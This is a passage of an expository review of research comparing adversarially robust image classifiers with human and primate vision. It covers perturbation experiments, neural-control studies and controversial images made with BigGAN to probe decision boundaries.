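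The 60% figure is important because steering people to a chosen class requires changes that mean the same thing to people as to the network, whereas an attack could make people stop seeing a dog simply by ruining the picture. The rate was higher, at 70%, when the images started from random static, but the images for some classes were often unconvincing. Participants had to pick one of nine animals, so a faint resemblance could be enough to lead them to the intended answer.

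The experiment also allows a rough comparison of how far human and network boundaries are from a photograph. An attack is most effective against the network that guided it, and nobody can run the same kind of attack on a person, so Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that had the same training but a different random seed. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did to make errors at the same rate. The robust boundary therefore seems to be about half as far from a photograph as the human one in these directions. This fits the earlier suggestion that a robust network's gradient can point towards the right class while its boundary is too close to the photograph.

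However, all the directions came from the robust network, so the experiment could not find inputs like Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, where people change their answer and the network does not. Directions from networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were also significantly worse at steering people's answers than directions from networks trained on $\ell_2$ ones.

### Perceived similarity and neural activity

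Other work compares robust networks with biological vision on tasks other than categorisation. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used the internal features of CLIP networks to build perceptual metrics, which measure how similar two images look (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*). When the networks were adversarially fine-tuned, the metrics outperformed existing ones without training for the similarity task (zero-shot). But two images can look alike and still belong to different classes, so a good metric does not guarantee a correct boundary.

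Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from two macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that supports object recognition. They predicted the responses at each recording site with a standard and a robust ResNet-50, which were about equally accurate on natural images. They then used each network to alter photographs so that a site's response should rise or fall in regular steps. The average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. These averages cover only five sites per monkey.

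*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises a larger evaluation by Prince, Wang and others. Networks that failed to control neurons tended to change fine details, which affected the neurons less. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found a similar pattern in human hearing. A robust network predicted brain responses to specially synthesised sounds much better than a standard one did, a difference that natural sounds had hidden.

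A network can predict neural activity well without having its class boundaries in the right place, if large changes in that activity can leave the visible object as it was. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust ResNet-50 to alter photographs so that they shifted the activity of small groups of neural sites, typically ten, in a chosen direction. The average shift was 2.7 times the standard deviation of the normal response to images, yet the altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers. The experiment did not measure categorisation or compare the robust network with a standard one.

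### Two robust networks against each other

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compared the boundaries of robust networks with the human one on images that the networks have trouble with, which none of the results above do. They generated each controversial image from two robust networks. The four networks they used were the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 42% to 62%.

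Controversial images made pixel by pixel for two robust networks are often unrecognisable. That exposes an error, but not necessarily in the boundary between the two classes, since training never taught the networks to separate objects from non-objects. Reznik and colleagues therefore made their images with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which always produces something like an object. Each image required the following steps:

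1. Choose two networks and give each a different target class, for example "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Describe a candidate image by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 are BigGAN's random input, and the other two set how strongly it draws on each target class.
3. Generate a batch of 22 candidates and compute $-\log p_A(\text{lion}) - \log p_B(\text{race car})$ for each. This is low only if both networks give their own target a high probability.
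4. Use the results to choose the next batch, for up to 500 batches. The search needs only the networks' outputs, so hidden gradients can't mislead it.

Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial images for each combination of ordered class pair (56, from eight classes) and network pair (six, from four networks), for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people classified 168 images each, so every image had ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

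An image targets a network if the search used that network to make the image. The human noise ceiling here is the share of people's choices that a majority vote can predict. The lower bound predicts each person's choice from the votes of the other nine people. If eight of the ten choose "lion", this prediction is right for 80% of them. If the ten split evenly between two options, it is always wrong, because most of the other nine chose the other option. The upper bound includes the person's own vote and counts a tie as half right.

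| Predictor of one person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those that target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Those that target two other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 60.7% to 73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All | 85.9% |

On the images that targeted each network, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so human inconsistency does not explain why the networks matched people's choices about 50% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, or on choices that people made with certainty. A measure that also accounts for how confident people and networks were, on a scale from −1 to 1, was weakly positive for the two convolutional networks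 (0.10 and 0.15) and not significantly above zero for the transformers.

The 17 further networks came from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard and were not used to make the images. Among them, agreement with people was not significantly related to robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered photographs or size. Pairs of networks agreed 67.2% of the time, about as often as networks agreed with people. The networks therefore don't seem to share a single boundary that differs from the human one.

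### What the design forces

The four networks' reported rates of agreement with people average 50% because of the experiment's design. The researchers chose images on which two targeted networks disagree, and each person's choice matches exactly one of the two, so the agreement rates for any pair add up to 100%. Each network appears in three of the six pairs, and every pair has the same number of images, so the four overall rates must average 50%.

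However, no individual rate has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with enough randomness added to match the real noise ceiling. That network agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices, depending on the network chosen. The other three would have averaged about 38%. The real result therefore rules out the possibility that only one of the four networks had nearly human boundaries.

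The experiment shows that all four networks make confident errors between recognisable classes, but it does not show how often robust networks disagree with people. Suppose all four networks matched people on 99% of the images that BigGAN can produce. The search would look for the remaining 1%, and the four rates would still average 50%. The disagreements were not hard to find, since eight searches per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 images, but each search could try up to 11,000 candidates.

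The results for the 17 further networks only partly avoid this problem. Reznik and colleagues excluded close relatives of the four targeted networks, but the rest still have similar training data and objectives, and often similar architectures. Images that divide two robust networks are probably also harder than average for other robust networks. Nobody selected the images to divide people, and the 81.3% figure would have been lower if someone had chosen images on which two particular people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that targeting an individual observer in this way is experimentally difficult. The 14-percentage-point gap is therefore real for these images, but it may be smaller for images chosen without regard to any network.

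### Whether robust training narrowed the gap

All 21 networks in the study had adversarial training, with no standard network for comparison. The study therefore shows that a gap remains between the networks' and people's categorisations, but not whether robust training narrowed, widened or did not change it. The 10,080 human judgements are public, so standard versions of the same architectures could be scored on the same images without recruiting new participants. That comparison would slightly favour the standard networks, because the images were selected to make robust networks disagree. A fairer design would add images selected to make two standard networks disagree, and others selected to make a standard network disagree with a robust one.

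Nearly all the experiments that include standard networks favour robust training. Feather and colleagues and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo give the strongest evidence, because they compared networks with the same architecture and measured human categorisation directly. Their findings are compatible with Reznik and colleagues' results, since a boundary can move towards the human one and still be far from it.

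But the favourable results may not extend to other kinds of image, because in every experiment the researchers built images by changing pixels freely. Standard networks failed largely because invisible or meaningless changes could produce the intended response, a weakness that robust training greatly reduces. BigGAN can't easily produce such changes, so on its images a network gains little from ignoring them. Performance there depends on where the boundary runs between one visible object and another, and nobody has yet compared standard and robust networks on that. The standard networks might even do better, as one did on Golan and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also cites less favourable studies, which report that robust networks still differ from people in which photographs they get wrong.

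The choice of norm may also explain part of the contrast. Reznik and colleagues tested only $\ell_\infty$-trained networks, the kind that had less influence on people's answers in the experiment with altered photographs. They note that their results may not generalise to other definitions of robustness.

### Labels far from the training images

Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training objective, which directly constrains labels only inside small boxes around the training photographs. Their generated images did not have to lie inside any box, yet people classified most of them consistently. The explanation also fits the lack of a relationship between the gap and robust accuracy, because a network can improve inside the boxes without changing its labels elsewhere.

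The same limit affected the experiments with circles and squares, but it can't be the whole explanation. Standard training constrains even less of the space than robust training. Both kinds of network still classify new photographs fairly well, although these also lie outside the boxes. Something in the architecture and the training procedure extends the labels to new images, and we don't yet know why it does so differently from people.

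Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as a possible remedy. An ordinary classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier learns how the images of each class are distributed, $p(x \mid y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\, p(j)}.$$

A generative classifier learns a distribution for each class, so it can't change the label of an input far from the training data without changing at least one of those distributions. In Golan and colleagues' experiment, the best predictor of people's ratings on MNIST was a classifier of this type, with a separate generative network for each digit. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was JEM, a hybrid that trains an ordinary network to classify and model images at the same time.

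JEM treats $\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of the image $x$. Ordinary training leaves this sum undetermined, and JEM's generative objective constrains it. However, the decision boundary depends on how the sum is divided between the classes, which the sum itself does not determine. The generative objective can therefore improve the boundary only indirectly, through the weights it shares with the classification objective.

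A fully generative classifier does determine the division, but far from the data that division depends on the assumed form of the distributions. With normal distributions of unequal variance, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier assigns inputs far from both classes to the class with the wider distribution. Whether people would agree depends on how they extend the two classes, and the data contain no information about that.

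The experimental support is also mixed. A simple generative classifier, which compares an image's pixels with those of the training images in each class, came second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10. The generative classifiers that did best on MNIST overall were worse than ordinary networks at predicting people's ratings of unaltered digits. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, JEM was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

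Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape much as people do, came close to human accuracy on unusual images and made errors similar to theirs. Reznik and colleagues say that no one has yet tested whether these classifiers also have more human-like boundaries at the scale of ImageNet.
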